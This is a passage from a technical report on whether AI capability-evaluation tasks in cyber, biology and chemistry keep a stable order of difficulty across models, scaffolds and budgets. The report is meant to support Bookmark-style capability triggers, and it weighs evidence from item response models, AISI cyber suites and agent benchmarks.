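
Some tasks' high difficulty may reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declined the request, for example through a safety filter. They released records of every attempt on 100 of the tasks, so other researchers can look for refusals and test whether the reversals between agents exceed what luck would produce. The remaining 150 tasks are private, to keep their solutions out of future training data.

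### Agreement about agents

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an item response model to decide which tasks to run or create next. AI agents wrote the 353 repair tasks, which cover six programming languages and 151 types of weakness. For calibration, the team ran six models in two scaffolds each, giving twelve systems. They evaluated nine models in all, and the best system fully repaired 28% of the programs.

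Their main model is the two-parameter one. They checked whether this choice mattered by comparing it with a Rasch model and a hierarchical model that also gives each agent its own strengths in particular languages and security categories.

| Model compared with the two-parameter model | Rank correlation of agents' abilities | Tasks in common among the next 20 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.96 | 16 |
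| Hierarchical | 0.98 | 18 |

This is good evidence that the choice of model hardly affects the ranking of the agents, but not evidence about the order of the 353 tasks. Errors in the difficulties of individual tasks mostly cancel when an agent's ability is estimated, as they did in the small human samples. The last column compares two sets of tasks chosen for how much they would reveal about the agents, and two models could choose the same 20 tasks but order them differently.

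The hierarchical model allows the order of task difficulty to vary between agents, because tasks are easier for an agent in the languages and categories where it has special strengths. A Bookmark panel would need to know how large those strengths are in logits, which the correlation of 0.98 does not show.

Twelve results per task are also weak evidence for an order of difficulty. If each system makes one attempt and has a 20% chance of solving the task, the standard error of the task's difficulty is 0.72 logits, before accounting for each model appearing twice. At that success rate, about 24 of the 353 tasks would go unsolved by chance alone. The true number is probably larger, since some tasks are much harder than others.

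A smaller experiment is more encouraging. Luo and colleagues created easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks by varying the size of the program, the number of vulnerabilities and the depth of the tests. One system attempted each version five times. It succeeded in 44% of attempts on the easy versions, 27% on the medium and 13% on the hard. For 73% of the tasks, the three versions came out in the intended order.

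Five attempts could hardly have produced a higher percentage, even though this one looks low for a booklet. If the three versions in every set had success chances of exactly 44%, 27% and 13%, about 66% of the sets would come out in the right order, counting ties as correct. The result is therefore compatible with a perfect order inside every set, at least for this one system. The steps between versions were 0.7 and 0.9 logits, far wider than the gaps between neighbouring pages in a long booklet.

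### Tasks that no system solves

The Rasch model cannot give a finite difficulty estimate for the 20 tasks that no agent repaired. When every attempt at a task fails, raising the estimate always makes the results more probable, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. By the same reasoning, it is negative infinity for a task where every attempt succeeds.

As an example, take ten systems, all with an ability of zero, that make four attempts each at three very hard tasks.

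| Task | True difficulty (logits) | Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 40 attempts fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4 | 1.8% | 48% | about 170 |
| F | 6 | 0.25% | 91% | about 1,200 |
| G | 8 | 0.03% | 99% | about 8,900 |

With these difficulties, there is a 43% chance that no system solves any of the three tasks. The evaluator would then have 40 failures on each task, and these results would fit all six possible orders of E, F and G equally well, even though G is four logits harder than E.

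A prior makes the estimates finite but leaves the tasks tied. Luo and colleagues gave every task's difficulty a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two logits, which makes the most probable difficulty of E, F and G 3.7 logits each. With a standard deviation of one it would be 2.6, and with a standard deviation of four it would be 4.9. If a panel placed its bookmark just after one of these tasks, the choice of prior could move the cut score by more than two logits.

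Multiple-choice questions have the same problem at a higher success rate, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, gave 3,773 such questions in biology and chemistry to twelve commercial models. They calculated each question's difficulty as

difficulty = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

where p is the share of models that answered correctly. The formula has no value when p is 0.25 or less, so they replaced those shares with 0.251.

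| Models answering correctly, out of 12 | Difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6.62 |
| 4 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 11 | −2.08 |
| 12 | −6.62 |

One more correct answer, from a model that may have guessed, can thus lower a question's difficulty by 4.5 logits. The 3,773 questions have at most ten different difficulties. This did little harm to comparisons between models, which were the purpose of Jin and colleagues' scale. When they recalibrated the questions without one of the models, the rank order of the models hardly changed. But a booklet ordered by these difficulties would have a wide, artificial gap just before its last group of questions, and no order within that group.

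Experts can place unsolved tasks by judgment, but if a biologist and a virologist disagree about E and G, they have no data to settle it, unlike a school panel. Some pairs can be ordered without any results, because a task that contains all of another plus a further stage can't be easier under the same budget. But most pairs in a varied suite are not nested in this way.

Partial credit is another possibility, since systems that all fail a task may complete different amounts of it. Luo and colleagues recorded whether each repair fully succeeded and also scored it out of 100. GLM-5.3 had the highest rate of complete repairs, but Kimi K3 had the highest average score, so nearly finishing a repair and finishing it apparently take somewhat different abilities. An order based on partial scores could therefore differ from the order in which systems will eventually complete the tasks, and a trigger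 depends on the order of completion.

Tasks that every system solves cause less trouble at first, because a trigger is rarely among the easiest tasks. But as models improve, they all solve more of the booklet, until the solved tasks reach the bookmark.

### How quickly a cyber suite runs out of hard tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a private suite of cyber tasks. AISI calls it "narrow" because each task tests a specific skill, such as reverse engineering or attacking a web application. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level.

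According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. By then, one model had also completed an expert-level task, the first to do so.

A few months later, models could solve even the suite's longest tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) that the model completes with a given probability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was not the leading model on cyber tasks and had a horizon of 16 minutes. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was twelve hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth too once AISI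 lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

These models' results therefore contain almost no information about the order of the six longest tasks. Weaker models still fail some of them, so an evaluator could order the tasks by those models' results, assuming that the same order applies to stronger models. For a trigger above the present frontier, the suite needs new, harder tasks. Few or no systems can solve such a task when an evaluator first adds it, so it goes at the end of the booklet with E, F and G, without a known order among them.

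A task is useful for calibration only while some systems solve it and others fail. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows from one hour to twelve in about 17 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Evaluators have to calibrate each group of tasks with whatever models developers release while the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy. But a trigger should fire when the first system reaches the dangerous level, before enough systems have solved the task to fix its place in the order.

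AISI acknowledged that it had fitted the trend to a small number of models, so it repeated the estimate leaving out each model in turn. The estimated doubling time before Claude Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend.

A stable trend does not imply a stable order of tasks, because the order is an input to the calculation. AISI fixes each task's length in advance, from timed experts for just over a third of the tasks and from experts' estimates for the rest. Each model's results then yield one number, its time horizon, and the trend is a curve through those numbers. Leaving out a model removes a point from the curve but does not change any task's length. (Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI is a separate question.)

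Suppose two models perform identically except on two ten-hour tasks, A and B. The first model always solves A and always fails B, and the second does the reverse. The models have the same time horizon, but A is easier for the first and B is easier for the second. Such reversals could occur throughout the suite without affecting the doubling time.

AISI's comparison of open and closed models offers some support for ordering tasks in broad bands. The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which come from other developers, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. If GLM-5.2 had done much better than the other two on expert tasks and much worse on apprentice ones, even a booklet divided into four bands would have been in doubt. But two models can have the same average over 8 or 25 tasks while solving different ones.

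### What outsiders can check in biology and chemistry

Public evidence about single tasks is much poorer for biology and chemistry. The large public calibrations cover other subjects, such as general knowledge (Takayama and Shimizu) and refusals and truthfulness (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues). The table below lists the most detailed results available for four suites closer to dangerous capabilities.

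| Suite | Size | Most detailed public results |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, security repair | 250 tasks | Every attempt on 100 tasks |
| AISI, narrow cyber suite | 96 tasks | Averages by difficulty level |
| Jin and colleagues, biology and chemistry | 3,773 questions | Scores by model and subject |
| AISI, biology and chemistry | Over 280 questions in each subject | Averages relative to human experts |

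Most of the questions in Jin and colleagues' test cover general science and come from public question sets and a Chinese university entrance examination. Only 304 concern specific hazards, and 265 of those are in chemistry. The models ranked much the same when the test was restricted to these 304 questions (rank correlation 0.93), so the general questions indicate fairly well which models score highest. But they reveal little about how hazardous questions rank in difficulty, particularly in biology, which has only 39 hazard-specific questions.

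Even the scores by subject suggest that one booklet for both sciences would be a mistake. Two versions of Claude Opus had opposite profiles.

| Model | Ability in biology (logits) | Ability in chemistry (logits) | Correct in biology | Correct in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | 1.11 | 78.4% | 78.6% |

When a biology question and a chemistry question have the same estimated difficulty, the biology question is 0.9 logits easier for Claude Opus 4.5, but the chemistry question is 1.5 logits easier for Claude Opus 4.8. The standard errors of the ability estimates are at most 0.16 logits, so this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

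Filtering is a likelier explanation. Jin and colleagues marked empty replies as wrong answers, and in their separate test of resistance to misuse, both models returned nothing in more than three quarters of the exchanges, apparently because of a filter between the model and the user. If the filter also blocked some biology questions for the newer model, that model's score would have fallen without any loss of knowledge. Scores for individual questions could settle this, but it is unclear whether outsiders can get them. The paper's comparison table lists these scores as open, but its availability statement omits them from the open materials and puts the question banks and raw answers under controlled access.

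AISI wrote its own biology and chemistry questions and reports models' results relative to those of people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology baseline in 2024. To prevent misuse, the institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. This is reasonable, since a list of the steps that models find hardest could help people with harmful aims, but it also means that outsiders cannot check whether two developers' models reach the same average by solving the same questions.

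Current reporting standards would not change this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report the number of items, one example with a response, summary statistics and a measure of uncertainty. A developer could comply in full without revealing how many tasks no model solved. If details are too sensitive to publish, the standard recommends showing them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

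*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for much more openness and introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from general benchmarks. In one example, a benchmark meant to test simple deduction asks which animal a character is afraid of. Its 1,000 questions fell into three clusters according to the animal in the correct answer. Models' results therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which total scores would not have shown. A private biology suite could have a similar flaw that only its owner could find.

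For sensitive material, the same paper suggests held-out questions, access for verified researchers and release after an embargo. An institute could meet some of a Bookmark panel's needs more simply by publishing its response matrix with numbered tasks and no descriptions. Outsiders could then count the unsolved tasks, calibrate the rest and look for pairs whose order differs between developers. The matrix would give little help to someone planning an attack. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a task is out of order because it needs an unusual skill, because a filter blocked it or because its scoring is faulty. To find that out, someone with clearance would have to read the task and the models' answers.

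## Whether a different scaffold or budget reorders the tasks

A response matrix describes how hard the tasks were with the scaffolds and budgets that the evaluator used. Developers keep improving their scaffolds, and an attacker may use one that no evaluator has tried. The order in the booklet therefore has to stay the same when the scaffold changes, as well as when the model does.

### Uniform and task-specific gains

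A better scaffold does no harm to the order if it helps equally with every task. The chance of success is then

logit P = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

The scaffold contributes the same amount to both tasks in any pair, so it cancels out when we compare them. It moves systems up the scale without changing the tasks' positions.

If the scaffold helps with some tasks more than others, the formula needs another term:

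logit P = model ability + scaffold ability + extra help on this task − task difficulty

The extra help averages zero across all tasks, so it is negative for some. Suppose a model has an ability of 0 in a basic scaffold, and tasks A and B have difficulties of 0 and 1.

| Scaffold | Gain on A (logits) | Gain on B (logits) | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 50% | 27% | 38% |
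| Better at everything | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| With a debugging tool | 0.7 | 2.3 | 67% | 79% | 73% |

The order reverses in the last row because the scaffold helps 1.6 logits more with B than with A, which is more than the one logit that separated the tasks. The two improved scaffolds have almost the same average, so an evaluator who looked only at total scores would not notice the reversal.

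A scaffold may also suit one model better than another. This changes which system is stronger, but it does not change the order of the tasks if the advantage is the same on every task. Much of the published research is about this match between models and scaffolds, and its results are easy to mistake for evidence about tasks.

### Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied the uniform formula to programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal. They hid the results of some combinations of model and scaffold, kept results for the same models and scaffolds in other combinations, and predicted which tasks the hidden combinations would solve. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen successful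 attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one.

| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 85% | 84% |
| Model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty | 93% | 92% |
| Rasch model that had seen the hidden results | 95% | 94% |

Adding the model's and scaffold's abilities predicts results nearly as well as the Rasch model in the last row, which has seen the answers. But both approaches give each task a single difficulty, so comparing them cannot show whether scaffolds reorder the tasks. The first row is more useful for a booklet because it shows that knowing only how often other systems solved a task is enough for fairly good predictions. This suggests that a coarse order carries over to new combinations of model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities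 may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested the additive formula by including a term for each model-scaffold pair, using 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bulut then divided the variation in the systems' abilities among the model, the scaffold and the pair.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
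|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model has run in only one scaffold, we can't tell how much of its performance is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. The crossed runs include only models that appear in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that have at least two models. On SWE-bench Verified, this leaves only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the 95% interval for the scaffold's share still runs from 2% to 39%.

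Statistical tests rejected strict additivity on both benchmarks, but the departure was small. Across all the SWE-bench runs, the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.54 logits, compared with 1.29 for the models. Some of the variation in pair effects comes from luck and unrecorded differences in version or budget, rather than a real match between model and scaffold. Bulut dropped two runs whose task results contradicted their reported scores. Keeping them would have raised the variance of the pair effects more than fivefold.

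None of this concerns the order of the tasks, because Bulut's pair term raises or lowers a system's ability on every task at once. Bulut's model has no term for a scaffold that helps with particular tasks. A scaffold could account for only 5% of the variation in ability and still reorder much of the booklet, because its gains on some tasks and losses on others would cancel out in the estimate of the system's ability.

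The simulations in the same paper also have this limit, because every simulated scaffold helped equally with every task. They show only how well an evaluator can recover a common order when one exists. Bulut created 160 artificial leaderboards, a check that Jiang and colleagues recommend for small samples, and the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. The true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, so the typical error was about 0.44 logits, roughly what one would expect from a few dozen systems.

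Bulut also found that the two-parameter model fitted the SWE-bench results better than the Rasch model. In the two-parameter model, two tasks' curves can cross, so even a uniform gain could move a system past the crossing point and reverse which task is harder for it. The booklet would still list the two tasks in their original order, which would no longer match their order of difficulty for the improved system.

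The real data offer some support for a coarse order. When Bulut hid a run and ranked its tasks by difficulties estimated from other runs, there was a 92% chance that a randomly chosen solved task ranked as easier than a randomly chosen failed one.

### When the better scaffold depends on the model

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals in an earlier set of 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions. They found nine cases in which the same two scaffolds had both run the same two models. In six, the advantage of one scaffold over the other differed significantly between the models. For example, an agent from the software company EPAM beat the Agentless scaffold when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it when both used GPT-4o.

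Across nine scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Some of this range comes from changes within a single scaffold, since three submissions labelled as EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. A scaffold's name is therefore not enough to identify it. Teams also chose their own models and put different amounts of effort into their submissions, so the differences are not purely effects of the software.

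The findings of Liu and colleagues and of Bulut are compatible, because a few scaffolds can rank differently from one model to another while the effects of model-scaffold pairs remain small on average. Neither finding shows that tasks change order of difficulty, since a pair effect that is the same for every task can produce any pattern of total scores. But task-specific help is one plausible cause of the scaffold reversals. If EPAM's agent helped mainly with tasks that GPT-4o could not finish even with that help, it would have raised Claude's score more than GPT-4o's.

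The same data also support a common order. In a typical pair among the 16 strongest submissions, the stronger system solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If their successes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 77.4%. Mostly the same tasks were within reach of these submissions, even though they used various scaffolds.

The top two submissions each solved 396 tasks, but only 378 of these were the same, so each solved 18 that the other failed. Pairing one system's 18 tasks with the other's gives 324 pairs whose order differs between the two systems. Each submission had only one recorded result per task, so luck may explain many of these reversals.

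### Scaffolds that change which tasks are solved

To find out whether scaffolds reorder tasks, an analyst needs a statistical model with a separate term for the combination of task and scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted such a model to 22 benchmarks from two public collections, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. It has separate terms for how much each task's difficulty depends on the AI model and on the scaffold.

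They first asked how reliably the benchmarks rank systems and models. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the systems or models being ranked. The figures below are for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Would new tasks rank the same systems in the same order? | 0.94–0.99 |
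| Would new tasks and scaffolds rank the models in the same order? | 0.15–0.84 |
| Do two scaffolds rank the models in the same order? | 0.15–0.85 |

The low figures are less of a problem for a capability trigger than they look, because an evaluator applying one tests a complete system and does not need to attribute the result to the model alone. The benchmarks measure complete systems very consistently.

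The finding about single tasks is a more serious problem for a booklet. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task difficulty varies more between scaffolds than between models. They conclude that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without making it stronger overall, as the debugging tool did in the example with tasks A and B.

The evidence for this is moderate. At odds of about five to one, the opposite conclusion could still be true, and each of the nine benchmarks was run with only two or three scaffolds. The 84% also concerns only which of the two kinds of variation is larger, but a Bookmark panel would need to know the size of the variation between scaffolds in logits. If each scaffold's extra help on a task has a standard deviation of half a logit, two tasks whose average difficulties are one logit apart come out in the opposite order in 8% of scaffolds.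 With a standard deviation of one logit, this rises to 24%.

Testing more models would not remove this source of error. If each scaffold's extra help has a standard deviation of one logit, an evaluator who calibrates tasks in only two scaffolds cannot get the standard error of a task's average difficulty below 1 / √2, or 0.71 logits, even with thousands of models. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit when ranking models. Even unlimited new tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10, because the benchmarks cover so few scaffolds.

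*ReCreate* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model tried to fix the same set of software issues in five scaffolds designed by humans. The model solved 147 issues in the best scaffold and between 102 and 119 in each of the other four. If the order of difficulty had been the same in all five and luck had played no part, the model would have solved the easiest issues up to some point in each scaffold and failed the rest.

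| | With one order and no luck | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Issues solved in at least one scaffold | 147 | 184 |
| Issues solved in all five scaffolds | 102 | 52 |

*ReCreate* attributes the gap to the scaffolds, which affect what the model inspects and which checks it runs. But luck can produce a similar gap. If the model had a 60% chance of resolving an issue with every scaffold, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99% of the time and all five only 8% of the time. Comparing the five scaffolds with five runs of the same scaffold would have made the experiment more informative.

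### A controlled comparison

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) first published the hypotheses, then ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions, with three attempts at each. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Its creators sorted the questions into levels of difficulty, and Starace used 53 from level 1 and 86 from level 2. The results can therefore show whether these two broad levels keep their order when the scaffold changes.

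In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another scaffold makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the following success rates.

| Scaffold | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 78% or more | 69% |
| Plan first, then execute | 84% | 86% |

Level 1 was easier by at least 0.4 logits with ReAct, but the levels were about equally hard with a plan. The two-point difference in the bottom row is too small to show that their order reversed.

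Claude Opus 4.7 showed a larger change. With ReAct it solved 83% of level 1 tasks and 56% of level 2 tasks. A scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater raised the level 2 rate to 84%, a gain of about 1.4 logits. No scaffold changed the level 1 rate by more than about three points. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault at the provider. If all those runs are counted as failures, the level 2 gain falls to 14 points, but the scaffold still helped with level 2 and not with level 1.

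This result is discouraging, because broad bands seemed a promising way to keep neighbouring pages from swapping. However, no combination of model and scaffold scored much above 85% on level 1, so some of the remaining questions may be faulty or too hard for all of these systems, which would have hidden a gain. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other scaffolds and no text editor, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. But tools are part of the scaffold, and merging two bands is equally bad for the booklet whether a change in tools or in planning causes it.

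The effect also varied by developer. At level 2, the planner, actor and rater helped all three Claude models once Starace had removed the faulty runs, but gave Gemini and GPT-5.5 no clear advantage. An evaluator therefore cannot apply one correction per scaffold to every model.

### Larger budgets

A limit on tokens or time turns an evaluation into what psychometricians call a speeded test, which violates an assumption of the Bookmark method. Until recently, a larger budget often made little difference because AI systems lost track of their work or repeated their mistakes.

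AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that AISI and Irregular ran on parts of their private suites of cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models from November 2025 gained more from large budgets than earlier models did.

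In a 40-task booklet, 8% is about three tasks. With a limit of 10 million tokens, these three would be at the back, tied with tasks that no system can solve with any number of tokens. A limit of 50 million would separate them from the unsolvable tasks.

A larger budget reorders tasks only if it helps with some more than others. The 8% does not show this, because a uniform gain would also turn some failures into successes, starting with the easiest of the unsolved tasks. Uneven gains are likely in cybersecurity, where some tasks are long and others are subtle. Suppose one task depends on a single flaw that a system notices early in 40% of attempts and never notices in the rest. Another task is routine but takes 20 million tokens, after which the system succeeds 80% of the time. The subtle task is easier with a limit of 10 million tokens, but raising the limit to 50 million reverses the order.

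AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of 2.1 logits. The five-item booklet used earlier to illustrate the Bookmark method spans only 3.5 logits. If the gain from a larger budget varied even moderately between tasks, many tasks would change places in the difficulty order.

Evaluators can cheaply test whether the budget reorders the tasks by running each attempt to the largest budget and recording when it succeeds. The same runs show which tasks the system would have solved at every smaller budget, provided it did not adapt its work to the limit. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 40 tasks by 30 systems would cost about $120,000. AISI's sample was too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI notes that other research suggests the gains may not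 continue for all software engineering tasks.

### Stable rankings of systems and unstable orders of tasks

Rankings of systems stay fairly stable when the scaffold changes. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used systems' results on a selection of a benchmark's tasks to predict how they would do on the whole benchmark. The study covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga left out one scaffold at a time, chose the tasks using the others, and predicted the results of the systems that used the missing one.

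With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92. The predicted scores were much less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation in the actual scores. Accurate rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but a trigger compares a system with a fixed point on the scale, so the scores must be accurate too.

The systems stay in the same order here even though the tasks do not, because a scaffold's gains and losses on individual tasks partly cancel in a system's overall score.

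Ndzomga also calculated the correlation between results on pairs of tasks. The average ranged from 0.03 on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench. Low correlations are normal because single successes and failures are so noisy. Even if every task measured the same ability, with a standard deviation of one logit among the systems, two tasks with success rates of 50% would have a correlation of only about 0.17 after one attempt each. The Mind2Web average is low even compared with that.

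Selecting only the hardest tasks gave the worst rankings, with an average correlation of 0.64. Ndzomga therefore recommends testing new systems only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier systems solved. This is good advice for a leaderboard, but a trigger set in advance depends on tasks outside that range.

The contrast between systems and tasks is clearest when the same questions appear in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested about 100 small models on mathematics problems in eleven languages and general knowledge questions in seven. Translation, like a scaffold, changes how a model encounters a task but not the underlying problem.

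| | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two languages' difficulty orders | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Questions whose difficulty shifted significantly relative to English | 48% | 32% |
| Average size of the shift among the questions tested | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |
| Correlation of model rankings when one language's difficulties choose the questions for another | 0.95 | 0.88 |

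The shifts in the table are adjusted for some languages being harder overall. At a correlation of 0.5, about a third of question pairs are in opposite orders in the two languages. The model rankings hardly changed, so an evaluator who checked only those rankings would have concluded that the translation was harmless.

Small samples are unlikely to be the main cause of the reordering, because calibrations on separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language. But two AI developers' scaffolds probably differ less than French and Telugu, whose difficulty orders had a correlation of 0.19. English and Spanish, at 0.67, may be a fairer comparison. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may handle unfamiliar languages more evenly. The experiment shows that changing how tasks are presented can reorder them while largely preserving the ranking of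 models, but it does not show how often scaffolds do this.

### Using one fixed scaffold

One solution is to use the same scaffold and budget to calibrate every task and test every new model. This would remove the variation between scaffolds from the response matrix. Any remaining reversals in task order would come from differences between the models or from luck, and repeated attempts could separate the two. A panel would also know which scaffold and budget its bookmark applied to.

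A standard scaffold can stand in well for others when the aim is to rank models. Terminal-Bench ran many models in a reference scaffold called Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 of these models from their runs in other scaffolds, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2.

But a badly chosen scaffold can make the results stable by doing the work itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which a system had to collect trade records from an unreliable source. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang and colleagues left these jobs to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones, the scores of eight models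 ranged from 0 to 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 1.

This kind of scaffold would make every task that depends on recovering from errors look easy. The booklet's order would be very stable across models, but it would rank the tasks with their hardest part removed. A scaffold that does too little can make a task look hard, and put it at the back of the booklet, because the system lacks a tool that anyone could download.

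A fixed scaffold may also favour one developer's models. Starace's planner, actor and rater suited the Claude models, so a booklet calibrated in that scaffold would reflect those models' best performance more closely than their rivals'.

The reply's main weakness is that it does not cover the same model with better tools. A trigger concerns what a model could help someone do, and that person does not have to use the evaluator's scaffold. If new tools helped equally with every task, the evaluator could test the model in the new scaffold and keep the old booklet and bookmark. If they helped mainly with the tasks just beyond the bookmark, those tasks might become easier for the new system than tasks before the bookmark, and the system's position on the old scale would no longer mean what the panel intended.

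Evaluators could reduce this problem by calibrating the tasks in several quite different scaffolds and placing each task by its success rate in the scaffold where systems solve it most often. This would be appropriate if an attacker can try several scaffolds and recognise a success. In the *ReCreate* experiment, the model solved 25% more issues across the five scaffolds than in the best one alone. Evaluators would have to repeat the attempts, because otherwise the highest success rate would often be due to luck.

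Testing every task in every scaffold to this standard would be too expensive, but the tasks near the bookmark matter most. To check one pair, the evaluator runs a model on both tasks in the old and the new scaffold. If success rates are near 50%, 100 attempts in each of the four combinations measure the change in the difficulty gap between the tasks with a standard error of 0.4 logits, which is enough to detect most shifts of one logit. At AISI's average of $10 per run, the check would cost about $4,000 for each model. With success rates near 10%, the same precision would take about 280 attempts per combination and cost about $11,000. Evaluators would need to repeat the check whenever a new scaffold included a new kind of tool, because they cannot tell from existing results which tasks that tool will make easy.

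## Ordering tasks by human time or predicted difficulty

An order of difficulty calculated from AI results has the weaknesses of those results, which come from few systems, related models and scaffolds that soon go out of date. Evaluators could instead order tasks by the time a person needs for each one, or by the difficulty predicted from the task's text. Both methods can rank a task before any AI system has attempted it, so they can also rank the tasks at the back of the booklet that no system solves.

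### A stopwatch in place of estimated difficulty

METR times people on software tasks and uses the time as the measure of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon that AISI later used for cyber tasks. METR's main version sets the success rate at 50% instead of 80%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula, which in words is

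logit P = constant − slope × log2(human time)

METR fits the constant and the slope separately for each model. The slope is the number of logits a model loses each time the human time doubles. A model with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

This is an item response model with measured times in place of estimated difficulties. Because the slope is positive for every model, longer tasks are harder for all of them. Like the Rasch model, the formula assumes the common order of difficulty that a booklet needs and does not test it.

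An order based on human time is at least fixed in advance. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Neither such a correction nor the release of a new model would change the order of tasks in a booklet ordered by human time.

A panel would still have to decide whose time to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testers with about five years of relevant experience on average, and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Many capability triggers concern help to novices, who may be slow at different tasks. Nobody can safely time either group making a real biological weapon, so a biology suite would need times for harmless substitute tasks.

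### How well the human times are known

Human times come from small samples too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four attempts at each of its 228 tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid time and used an expert's value.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which implies that people's times for one task typically differ by about that much. With that spread, if four different people complete each task, two tasks whose true times differ by a factor of two will come out in the wrong order 12% of the time.

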